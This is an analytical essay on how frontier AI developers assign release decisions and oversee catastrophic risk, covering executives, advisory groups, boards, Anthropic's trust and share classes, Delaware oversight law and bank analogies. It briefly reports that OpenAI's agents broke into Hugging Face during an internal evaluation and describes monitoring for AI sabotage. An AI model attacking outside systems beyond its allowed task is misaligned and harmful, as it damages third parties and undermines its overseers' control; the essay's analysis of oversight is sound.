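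The two companies also treat marginal risk differently. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI lets itself relax its requirements, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, that it publicly acknowledges the change, and that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. Those conditions on the outcome are stricter than Anthropic's, but OpenAI leaves the decision with its executives, while Anthropic requires a more senior body to decide when the same argument is used.

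In December 2025, OpenAI said it would set up another advisory group, the Frontier Risk Council, in which experienced cyber defenders from outside the company would work closely with its teams (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*).

### Google DeepMind's councils and four other developers

Google DeepMind gave these decisions to committees, while OpenAI and Anthropic name individuals. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 set alert thresholds that a model was meant to reach before it became dangerous. When a model reached one, staff had to write a response plan for "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve. Google's examples were the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council was also responsible for periodically reviewing how the company applied the framework.

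A separate check applied before a model became generally available. If the model had reached a dangerous level of capability, the appropriate body had to judge its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Google listed the councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so it didn't commit to sending any particular kind of plan to a particular council. A plan for a biological threat might have gone to one of them or to all three. Committees make it harder for one executive to push a launch through, but they also let each member blame the others for a bad decision. Google revised the framework in September 2025, so its assignments may have changed.

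Four other developers described who would make these decisions in policies from 2025. Meta's Frontier AI Framework gave the decision to "a leadership team", which could approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework assigned it to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates. Under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, evaluators who found that a model had crossed a critical threshold had to report to the senior vice-president of the team developing it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviewed the safeguards. In its Risk Management Framework, xAI said it intended to designate "risk owners" for areas such as weapons and loss of control.

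In the table, "not stated" means the company's published policy didn't settle the point. The last five rows describe policies from 2025, which the companies may have replaced.

| Company | Who decides | Who advises | Whether anyone else can block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff experts, internal critics, usually some outsiders | The board and the trust, when marginal risk plays a major role |
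| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designated person | Safety Advisory Group | The advisory group can't. The board can reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind | One or more corporate councils | Staff who write the response plan and safety case | Not stated, beyond a council's power to withhold approval |
| Meta | A leadership team, members not stated | Research and product teams, other reviewers as needed | Not stated |
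| Microsoft | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Staff who assess the model and recommend deployment | Not stated |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | The team that tests for critical capabilities | Not stated |
| xAI | Not stated for releases, though it planned owners for risk areas | Not stated | Not stated |

Only Anthropic's policy requires someone in a second named role to approve the decision alongside the chief executive. Leaders at OpenAI and Microsoft can delegate the decision, so someone who knows the policy may still not know who approved a particular launch.

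### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

In 2026 Anthropic's two approvers faced the question of whether AI had begun to speed up AI research so much that progress was self-reinforcing. No single test could settle this, but if the answer was yes, new dangers could arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them.

Under the policy, a model can cross this threshold in two ways. It might be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Or Anthropic might "observe or expect" progress at double the usual rate, if automation is a plausible major cause and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. For example, if AI training ordinarily becomes nine times more powerful each year, through a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in methods, then doubling the rate would fit two years of progress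 into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The usual rate is hard to determine because it is the rate at which AI would improve if AI weren't contributing much to the research. In July, Anthropic revised the threshold to address one version of this problem, in which AI tools double the speed of research while harder problems halve it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

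Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) gave its length as 186 pages and reported Anthropic's position that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards.

METR, which had access to internal data, disagreed with part of that assessment, concluding that the report had understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. Its review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers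 move faster.

Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

METR's estimate doesn't by itself prove that Anthropic should have declared the threshold met in August. Well-specified tasks are only part of what the policy calls aggregate capabilities, and METR compared recent progress with a period when AI was already helping researchers somewhat. Anthropic may also have seen new evidence between August and November. But if METR is right about the August report, the error remained after an internal draft, a round of staff criticism and two executive approvals. Staff may have missed the error, or raised it and lost the argument. The internal criticism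 would show which, but it isn't public.

Declaring the threshold met did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Before February 2026, the company had promised to reduce its own risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, because it thinks that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. Its plan for models past this threshold includes logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for sabotage or other suspicious behaviour. For the industry, Anthropic goes further and recommends a strong argument that even a malicious insider couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. It notes that this would probably require controls that restrict a company's own chief executive.

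Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has or is about to have a model past the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must match their overall level of safety before going ahead. In both situations, somebody at Anthropic first has to judge what competitors are doing. The policy also lets the company pause in any other circumstances.

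Anthropic's November statement applies the promises of delay, and a requirement for outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, to "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold. But if Anthropic met the threshold only because of what it expects from future models, the wording leaves it unclear whether any current model counts as highly capable. Under the last of the six duties, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides this, and the decision determines which of the company's promises are already in force.

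### OpenAI's pause on Astra

OpenAI's rules require it to halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It had to apply this rule for the first time in August 2026. A model reaches that level for cyberattacks if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

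OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, confirmed that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work involving Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and allowed the rest to continue. Some of the slowdown had begun earlier, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

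| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and paused Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, with its largest planned run still on hold |
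| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. It was an obvious place to be cautious, because models at this stage often run code and use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The company estimated that monitoring alone took computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models were using. The expense and delays suggest that the pause was more than a publicity exercise. But the pause was also short, and Astra went on sale four weeks after OpenAI first decided that it couldn't rule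 out the Critical level.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads "specified". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) treated the slowdown as something the framework required. On a generous reading, the stricter controls OpenAI set out on 7 August satisfied the condition, so it could continue any work that met them. On a stricter reading, a list of controls written within a day of the discovery is not a standard, and all further development of Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had one. The framework offers little guidance because its detailed examples of safeguards cover only the lower "High" level. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the company was still rewriting it when Astra reached that level.

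OpenAI has not said who made the decision. Its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September use "we" throughout, and none mentions the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, says "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is almost exactly the finding its framework assigns to the advisory group. Readers can't tell whether the group made that finding or the leadership acted without it.

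The public statements offer only hints about who made the decisions. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Sam Altman, the chief executive, defended the pause on X, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, but this doesn't show that he ordered it. Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, discussed the pause with reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It is reasonable to infer from the framework that Altman, or somebody he had designated, had the authority to make the final decisions to accept Astra's remaining risk and release it, but OpenAI has not confirmed who made them.

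The same uncertainty applies to the advice. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in spring 2025, left OpenAI in July, just before the group faced its most important judgment to date. OpenAI's framework calls for the chair to rotate, so Agarwal may have handed over the role before leaving.

OpenAI was clearer about small decisions. Under its new monitoring system, the most serious alerts go to safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity without having to persuade an executive first. OpenAI has published no comparable rule for decisions about a whole model. Its leadership has to weigh the evidence and decide, with no deadline after which they must stop if they are still uncertain.

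### The chief executive's conflict of interest

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive who decides what catastrophic risk to accept also answers to investors for the company's growth. Critics see this dual role as a basic flaw.

Suppose launching early would earn a company $500 million but carry a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing the public $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, twice the gain, so the company ought to wait. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $300 billion, its own expected loss is at most $300 million, and a chief executive who thinks only of shareholders will launch.

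Astra's ability to find security flaws made it both valuable to defenders and dangerous in the hands of attackers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream and had made them a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic. Eight days after the launch, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra had strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

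The usual reply is that only a chief executive can really stop a launch. When OpenAI paused Astra, it interrupted training, moved research onto new systems, postponed a product and informed the White House of the delay. No safety officer controls all of that. An officer with a veto and no budget could refuse a release but not pay for the safeguards that would make it acceptable. Some options also depend on other companies. Siddiqui reported that Altman had told staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, which a staff safety officer could not negotiate.

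The events of August give this reply some support, since OpenAI paused to its own detriment under a chief executive who had every reason to want a launch. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons for caution, because its agents had just attacked another company and a second attack before a share sale could have been ruinous. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. Caution is harder to count on when only a few employees know about a danger, because customers, investors and the press won't punish the chief executive for going ahead.

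Anthropic's experience is ambiguous as well. Understating how fast its research was accelerating would have postponed some inconvenient duties, which fits the critics' account. But a company selling shares would also want investors to hear about rapid progress, so commercial pressure could have pushed the August report in either direction. The explanation may simply be that the threshold was hard to define, even for the people who wrote it.

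The reply explains why a chief executive must be able to stop a launch, but it doesn't justify letting the chief executive approve one alone. A company could let any one of several people stop a launch but require two of them to approve it, including one with no responsibility for revenue. Anthropic's joint approval is close to this, although the policy doesn't require the Responsible Scaling Officer to be free of commercial duties. OpenAI's process is further from it, because the person who decides also appoints the group that gives the second opinion and can ignore its advice.

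Such a veto has drawbacks. People will blame its holder for a disaster but rarely for delaying a useful product, so the holder will tend to be too cautious. If that slows a careful developer while careless ones carry on, the world could end up less safe, as Anthropic argues about pausing alone. These drawbacks seem acceptable for the small number of models that reach the highest danger levels, where a few weeks' delay does little harm compared with a serious mistake. The holder would also need protection from dismissal. OpenAI's restructuring terms, negotiated with two state attorneys general, already provide part of this arrangement. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, they require directors to consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions, which a chief executive deciding on a launch cannot do.

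## What boards, board committees and Anthropic's trust oversee

The chief executives who accept catastrophic risks answer to boards of directors, which can dismiss them. Nobody on the staff has that power. Directors don't write threat models or run tests, and most are part-time and have other jobs.

### What a board can do about a tail risk

Suppose staff believe that thieves could probably steal the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen. The board can demand information, such as a report from the head of security on the result of every practice attack. It can set a limit, such as barring the training of a more capable model until outside testers have tried and failed to reach the weights. It can also block a release and replace executives who ignore the limit.

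Of the six jobs that make up ownership, a board is best placed to do the checking, and it can reserve some of the accepting for itself. It can't run the planning because it doesn't have enough time. A committee that meets six times a year for four hours has 24 hours a year for all the company's risks combined, which is about three days' work for a full-time threat modeller. Directors can, however, insist that each scenario has an executive owner, and then question that person.

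Directors learn most of what they know from the executives they supervise, so they can do little about a danger that nobody mentions to them. Firing a chief executive can also fail. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recalls that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

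An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, so we can't infer from this episode how staff would react if a board dismissed someone over a dangerous model. They might be more sympathetic to the board. But a board can't rely on its legal right to dismiss a chief executive if employees are willing to leave with that person.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

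OpenAI Group PBC, which owns OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which the Foundation says governs safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", including the company.

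Altman was a member of the committee when OpenAI set it up in May 2024. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee's present powers come from a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, as part of the restructuring that created the public benefit corporation. The committee can require changes to safety procedures, and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

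That last power is especially useful for tail risks. If a model seemed capable of something OpenAI doesn't track, such as mass manipulation, the committee could stop it without first proving that it had crossed a threshold, while the Safety Advisory Group could only recommend a delay.

The committee's power over releases is less useful for models that OpenAI hasn't released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nine months after the committee's new powers took effect, were taking part in an internal evaluation. The committee could have required stricter isolation for such tests, because its authority over safety procedures isn't limited to products, but it would have needed to know beforehand how the tests were set up.

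Very little is public about how the committee has used its powers. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place, but he cited confidentiality in declining to say whether it had ever halted or changed one. Outsiders also don't know whether the committee asked for the Astra pause, approved it or was only told about it. Directors have good reasons to keep their discussions private, but OpenAI could publish the number of releases the committee had delayed each year without revealing any model's weaknesses.

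Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and evaluated frontier models for the US government. When it announced the appointment, the Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". Christiano described alignment as "a difficult technical problem".

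Christiano has a vote on the Foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. He recuses himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His recusals avoid a conflict of interest, but they also prevent the government from using one of its most experienced evaluators to test models.

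### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. TIME reported that this status makes it harder for shareholders to sue a board for putting safety ahead of profit. But it doesn't make directors put safety first. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law lets directors balance public interests against profit but makes them accountable only to stockholders. So in 2023 the company created a second body and gave it the power to choose directors.

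The trust holds a special Class T share that lets it elect a majority of Anthropic's board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the original design, which the three drafted as the company's outside lawyers. The trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four.

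The trust took a long time to get a working majority on the board. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, notes that Anthropic announced a trust-appointed majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. Another director, Jay Kreps, stepped down on 22 May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a blog post by loops (2026), reports that his seat was still empty in early October. For more than four months, then, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. If it had split along those lines, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have broken the tie under the company's charter at the time.

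Trustees need to know what is happening at Anthropic to choose directors well. They receive each Risk Report. Under the 2023 design, they can also request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid costs far out of proportion to the benefit. The right to request resources would presumably let trustees ask for an outside review of, for example, the company's defences against theft of model weights.

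Anthropic must also notify the trust before taking certain major steps. One example, which loops found in the charter, is transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. This notice gives trustees time to raise the matter with the directors they elected, or to replace those directors, but it doesn't let them veto the step.

It is less clear whether trustees can block anything directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust could block important decisions but that its terms were undisclosed. One such power, the trust's vote on Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, is public. Otherwise the trust works mainly through directors and advice. The newsletter Popular AI reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) that the company's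 share prospectus explicitly denies trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. The trust therefore doesn't own planning for any catastrophic scenario, but it selects most of the directors who oversee the people who do.

Four trustees were serving in late October 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*:

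- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and joined the trust in July;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and government science adviser, who joined in October.

The fifth seat had been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

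Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting Anthropic. Anthropic says the trustees own no equity in the company, receive no share of its profits and are paid only for their time and service.

### The founders' share and the trust's removal

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and it began trading on 19 November. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of stock.

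| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
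| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The single Class F share lets the founders elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, and win almost any other shareholder vote. If most of the founders can't agree, the share follows the public's votes, so if Class A holders split 60 to 40, the founders' votes split the same way (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Issuing new stock doesn't dilute the share. It disappears once the company has had fewer than three of its seven founders for 90 days.

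Suppose Dario Amodei wanted to release a dangerous model and the four directors elected by the trust did not. If the board took up the question, those four could outvote the other three and, in principle, replace Amodei. The founders could not use their 50.1% to remove those directors, so they would have to act against the trust itself.

Stockholders may be able to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under the 2023 design, trustees and stockholders can amend those powers by agreement, but a large enough majority of stockholders can also act alone. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects investors, and say that the required majority grows over time. Fried and Reiter (2026) call it a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. An early blog post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the concern that this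 provision might give investors the real power.

In October, loops found no such override in the company's charter, which required the trust's consent to convert its special share into an ordinary one. The override was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, has since concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders, voting together with employees, can overrule the trust.

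If so, the main threat to the trust comes from inside the company. Outside investors can't remove the trustees for delaying a profitable model, which is probably what Anthropic intended. But the founders, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check, could remove them if employees joined in. Many employees took the job because they care about safety, but they also own stock, and a long delay to a flagship model could cost them a lot of money.

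The founders will eventually lose control of Anthropic, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run it once enough of them have left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says the board will then divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, so an outsider trying to take over could not replace all the directors at once. Anthropic has also planned for someone else getting hold of the trust's share, in which case directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

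### Which board committee has catastrophic risk

At Anthropic, the board's safety and risk committee is the obvious body to oversee planning for catastrophic scenarios. Reuters reported in October that it had two members, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Narasimhan is a physician and the chief executive of Novartis. Anthropic says he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines there. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and a deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. Neither is an AI researcher, but drug companies, like AI developers, have to decide whether the evidence of a product's safety is strong enough to sell it.

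A board committee doesn't necessarily decide whether a model launches. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, two executives ordinarily make that decision, so the committee may learn about a launch only after they have approved it. OpenAI's committee is stronger on this point, at least on paper, because it has explicit written power to stop a release.

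Catastrophic AI risk is harder to find on the boards of the big technology companies, which have many other businesses. Their proxy statements and committee charters around 2024 put it under broad headings:

- Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, gave oversight of the company's major risks to its Audit and Compliance Committee.
- Microsoft gave responsible AI to its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee.
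- Meta used an Audit and Risk Oversight Committee for its main risks, including cybersecurity.
- Amazon divided the subject, with legal and regulatory risks going to its Audit Committee and social responsibility to its Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee.

The companies may have changed these assignments since. In 2024, a member of Alphabet's committee would have had to deal with accounting, privacy and competition cases as well as the risk of a model helping someone make a weapon. That year, one group of shareholders seeking clearer duties asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to its audit committee's charter, and another asked Amazon to create a board committee on AI. Both boards opposed the proposals, and shareholders voted them down.

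A committee also depends on the full board's power over the chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so a decision by its directors to dismiss him would stand only if he allowed it.

Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, propose changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level AI safety committee. US rules already require large banks to have a risk committee. A legal requirement would make it harder for a company to abolish the committee just before a difficult decision. But it wouldn't ensure that the committee had good information, and directors' failure to get information was central to two Delaware cases.

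### What Delaware law expects of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what duties their directors owe the company. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, these have included a duty of oversight. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to the board's attention, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its reports.

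For years such claims almost never succeeded, but the Delaware Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* showed that they could. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. The company recalled all its products and ran short of cash. A stockholder obtained the board's records and used them to argue that the directors had never really overseen food safety.

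The records suggested that Blue Bell's board had lacked:

- a committee responsible for food safety;
- any procedure requiring managers to tell the board about safety problems;
- a schedule for discussing food safety regularly;
- any sign in its minutes that directors had heard about the worrying test results that managers received in the years before the outbreak.

Blue Bell replied that it had safety manuals and government inspections, and that managers discussed operations with the board. The court held that this wasn't enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company whose only product was ice cream, so the board itself had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it, even if managers had their own safety system.

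In 2021, Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to a much larger company, Boeing. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. According to the stockholders' complaint, Boeing's board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety and set aside no regular time to discuss it. The risks its audit committee dealt with were mostly financial. Safety complaints from employees had no reliable route to the directors.

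The court let the claim against the directors go ahead on both grounds. It found that they had plausibly failed to set up a system, and had plausibly ignored a warning by treating the first crash largely as a publicity problem and not promptly investigating whether the aircraft was safe. Boeing's directors settled later that year for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company.

Both rulings decided only that the stockholders' allegations, if true, were serious enough for the cases to continue, and neither case reached a trial verdict. The rulings still give AI developers a fairly specific list of things a board should have.

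A frontier developer is more like Blue Bell than a conglomerate. Nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from its models, so a court could readily treat their safety as mission critical. A Responsible Scaling Policy that staff follow wouldn't be a full defence, just as Blue Bell's manuals weren't, because the board would need its own flow of information. Anthropic's board gets this from the Risk Reports and from its safety and risk committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, so a plaintiff might ask what the company's own board had done.

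Warnings matter as well. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's directors can't claim they didn't know its agents might attack outside systems during a test. If a similar attack followed and the minutes showed that the board had treated the first as a public relations problem, the case would look a lot like the one against Boeing.

But the duty is narrow, because stockholders must show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were failing to do their job. A board that sets up a committee, reads its reports and still makes a terrible decision usually won't be liable. The courts are also more willing to find a breach when the company has broken a law than when it has taken a bad business risk. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The judge accepted that cybersecurity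 was critical to the business, but the directors had assigned it to committees, however passive, and the company hadn't violated any clear legal requirement.

That distinction used to make the duty nearly irrelevant to AI catastrophes, because almost no law covered them. Now that California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, a board that knew its company was breaking its own framework would face a much greater risk of liability. A scenario the framework omits would still look like a business risk. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty of oversight to officers within their own areas of responsibility, so if a developer makes an officer responsible for a risk, stockholders may be able to sue that officer.

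Money recovered in these cases goes to the company, because the stockholders sue on its behalf. Victims of a pandemic would have to bring their own claims. A judgment of a few hundred million dollars, largely covered by insurance, is tiny next to a catastrophe that costs a trillion. The cases are most useful before anything goes wrong, when a company's lawyers can tell the directors to put safety on the agenda and keep minutes.

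### Time, expertise and independence

Critics doubt that part-time directors can keep up with a frontier developer. When OpenAI released Astra, a committee that waited for the final assessment would have had two days to read it, question the staff and decide whether to stop the launch. But OpenAI may well have briefed its committee throughout August. The only real remedies are to involve directors early or to forbid a launch until they have had the evidence for a fixed number of days.

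Doubts about expertise apply more to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Kolter and Christiano both study how AI systems fail. Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees for expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise, but the AI safety specialists had left by 2026. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston said the trust seemed well equipped to think about foreign policy and economic disruption, but less equipped to think about losing control of a model. Stubbs brings scientific judgment, but as a physicist rather than an AI safety specialist. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body and "not an AI safety body".

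A director would have needed considerable technical knowledge, or an adviser who had it, to notice the understatement that METR found in the August Risk Report. The trust could use its right to request resources to pay for such an adviser. Giving the vacant fifth seat to an alignment researcher would also help. Anthropic might reply that it already employs plenty of AI researchers, and that directors and trustees need other skills. Few alignment researchers have, like Bernanke, managed a tail risk that actually happened. This defence is fair only when the questions are about judgment.

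Independence is the hardest of the three to secure. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's company, and Bret Taylor chairs both. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano has no vote on the company's board. These are sensible precautions, but most of the Foundation's other directors also have a duty to the business.

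Anthropic's trustees have no stake in its profits, but Cuéllar's move to an executive job shows that a company can also influence its overseers through the prospect of employment. Nobody has suggested that this affected his conduct as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason not to annoy its managers, and making trustees wait two years before joining the company would remove most of that incentive. One-year terms add to the pressure, because a trustee who makes trouble can stay on only if reelected by colleagues, who must consult the company. Anthropic is also using an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the board committee that handles nominations.

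Commercial pressure on these people is growing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic had committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power, or about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter level of $17 billion. Directors who halted a major model would have to explain how the company would meet those commitments.

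Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite danger, that guardians will be too independent. Their example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, whose independent board kept authority over its social mission after Unilever bought the company. They say those guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. According to Fortune's report on the paper, only three companies have ever given such people power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

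There is a trade-off in how easily guardians can be removed, although three cases are too few to support a general rule and an ice-cream company's politics are a poor guide to model safety. Guardians will hesitate to make an unpopular decision if founders or investors can remove them for it, but if nobody can remove them, nobody can correct their mistakes. For catastrophic risk, a company could reduce the problem by giving guardians a narrow power that is hard to take away. A committee that can only delay a release, perhaps for 60 days at a time and with written reasons, can't do a company much lasting damage, so there is less need for a way to overrule it. OpenAI's committee comes closest to this because its main power is to block a release, and OpenAI set out that power in an agreement with a state attorney general, which would make it awkward to withdraw quietly.

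## Risk officers and internal auditors, compared with banks

A board that hears about danger only from the chief executive can't easily tell when that account is incomplete. Large banks deal with this by employing two senior people who can go to directors without the chief executive's permission. The chief risk officer challenges the managers who take risks, and the head of internal audit tests whether everyone, including the risk officer, is doing their job properly. AI developers have people who do parts of both jobs, but few of them have the same independence.

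### How a large bank assigns a tail risk

Take a bank that puts its customers' deposits into long-term bonds. If interest rates rise sharply, the bonds lose value. If many customers then ask for their money at once, the bank has to sell bonds at a loss, and a large enough loss will ruin it. At a well-run bank, the work of managing this scenario falls to four parties:

- The treasurer, who buys the bonds, owns the risk. The treasurer decides how many to hold, within a limit that the board has approved, and has to explain any breach.
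- The chief risk officer measures the danger separately, with the risk department's own staff and models. If the treasurer assumes that customers are loyal, the officer asks what happens if they aren't.
- The board's risk committee reviews the limit, and hears directly from the officer when the officer and the treasurer disagree.
- Internal auditors check whether staff calculate the limit correctly, whether anyone acts on breaches, and whether the risk department really challenges the treasurer. They report to the board's audit committee.

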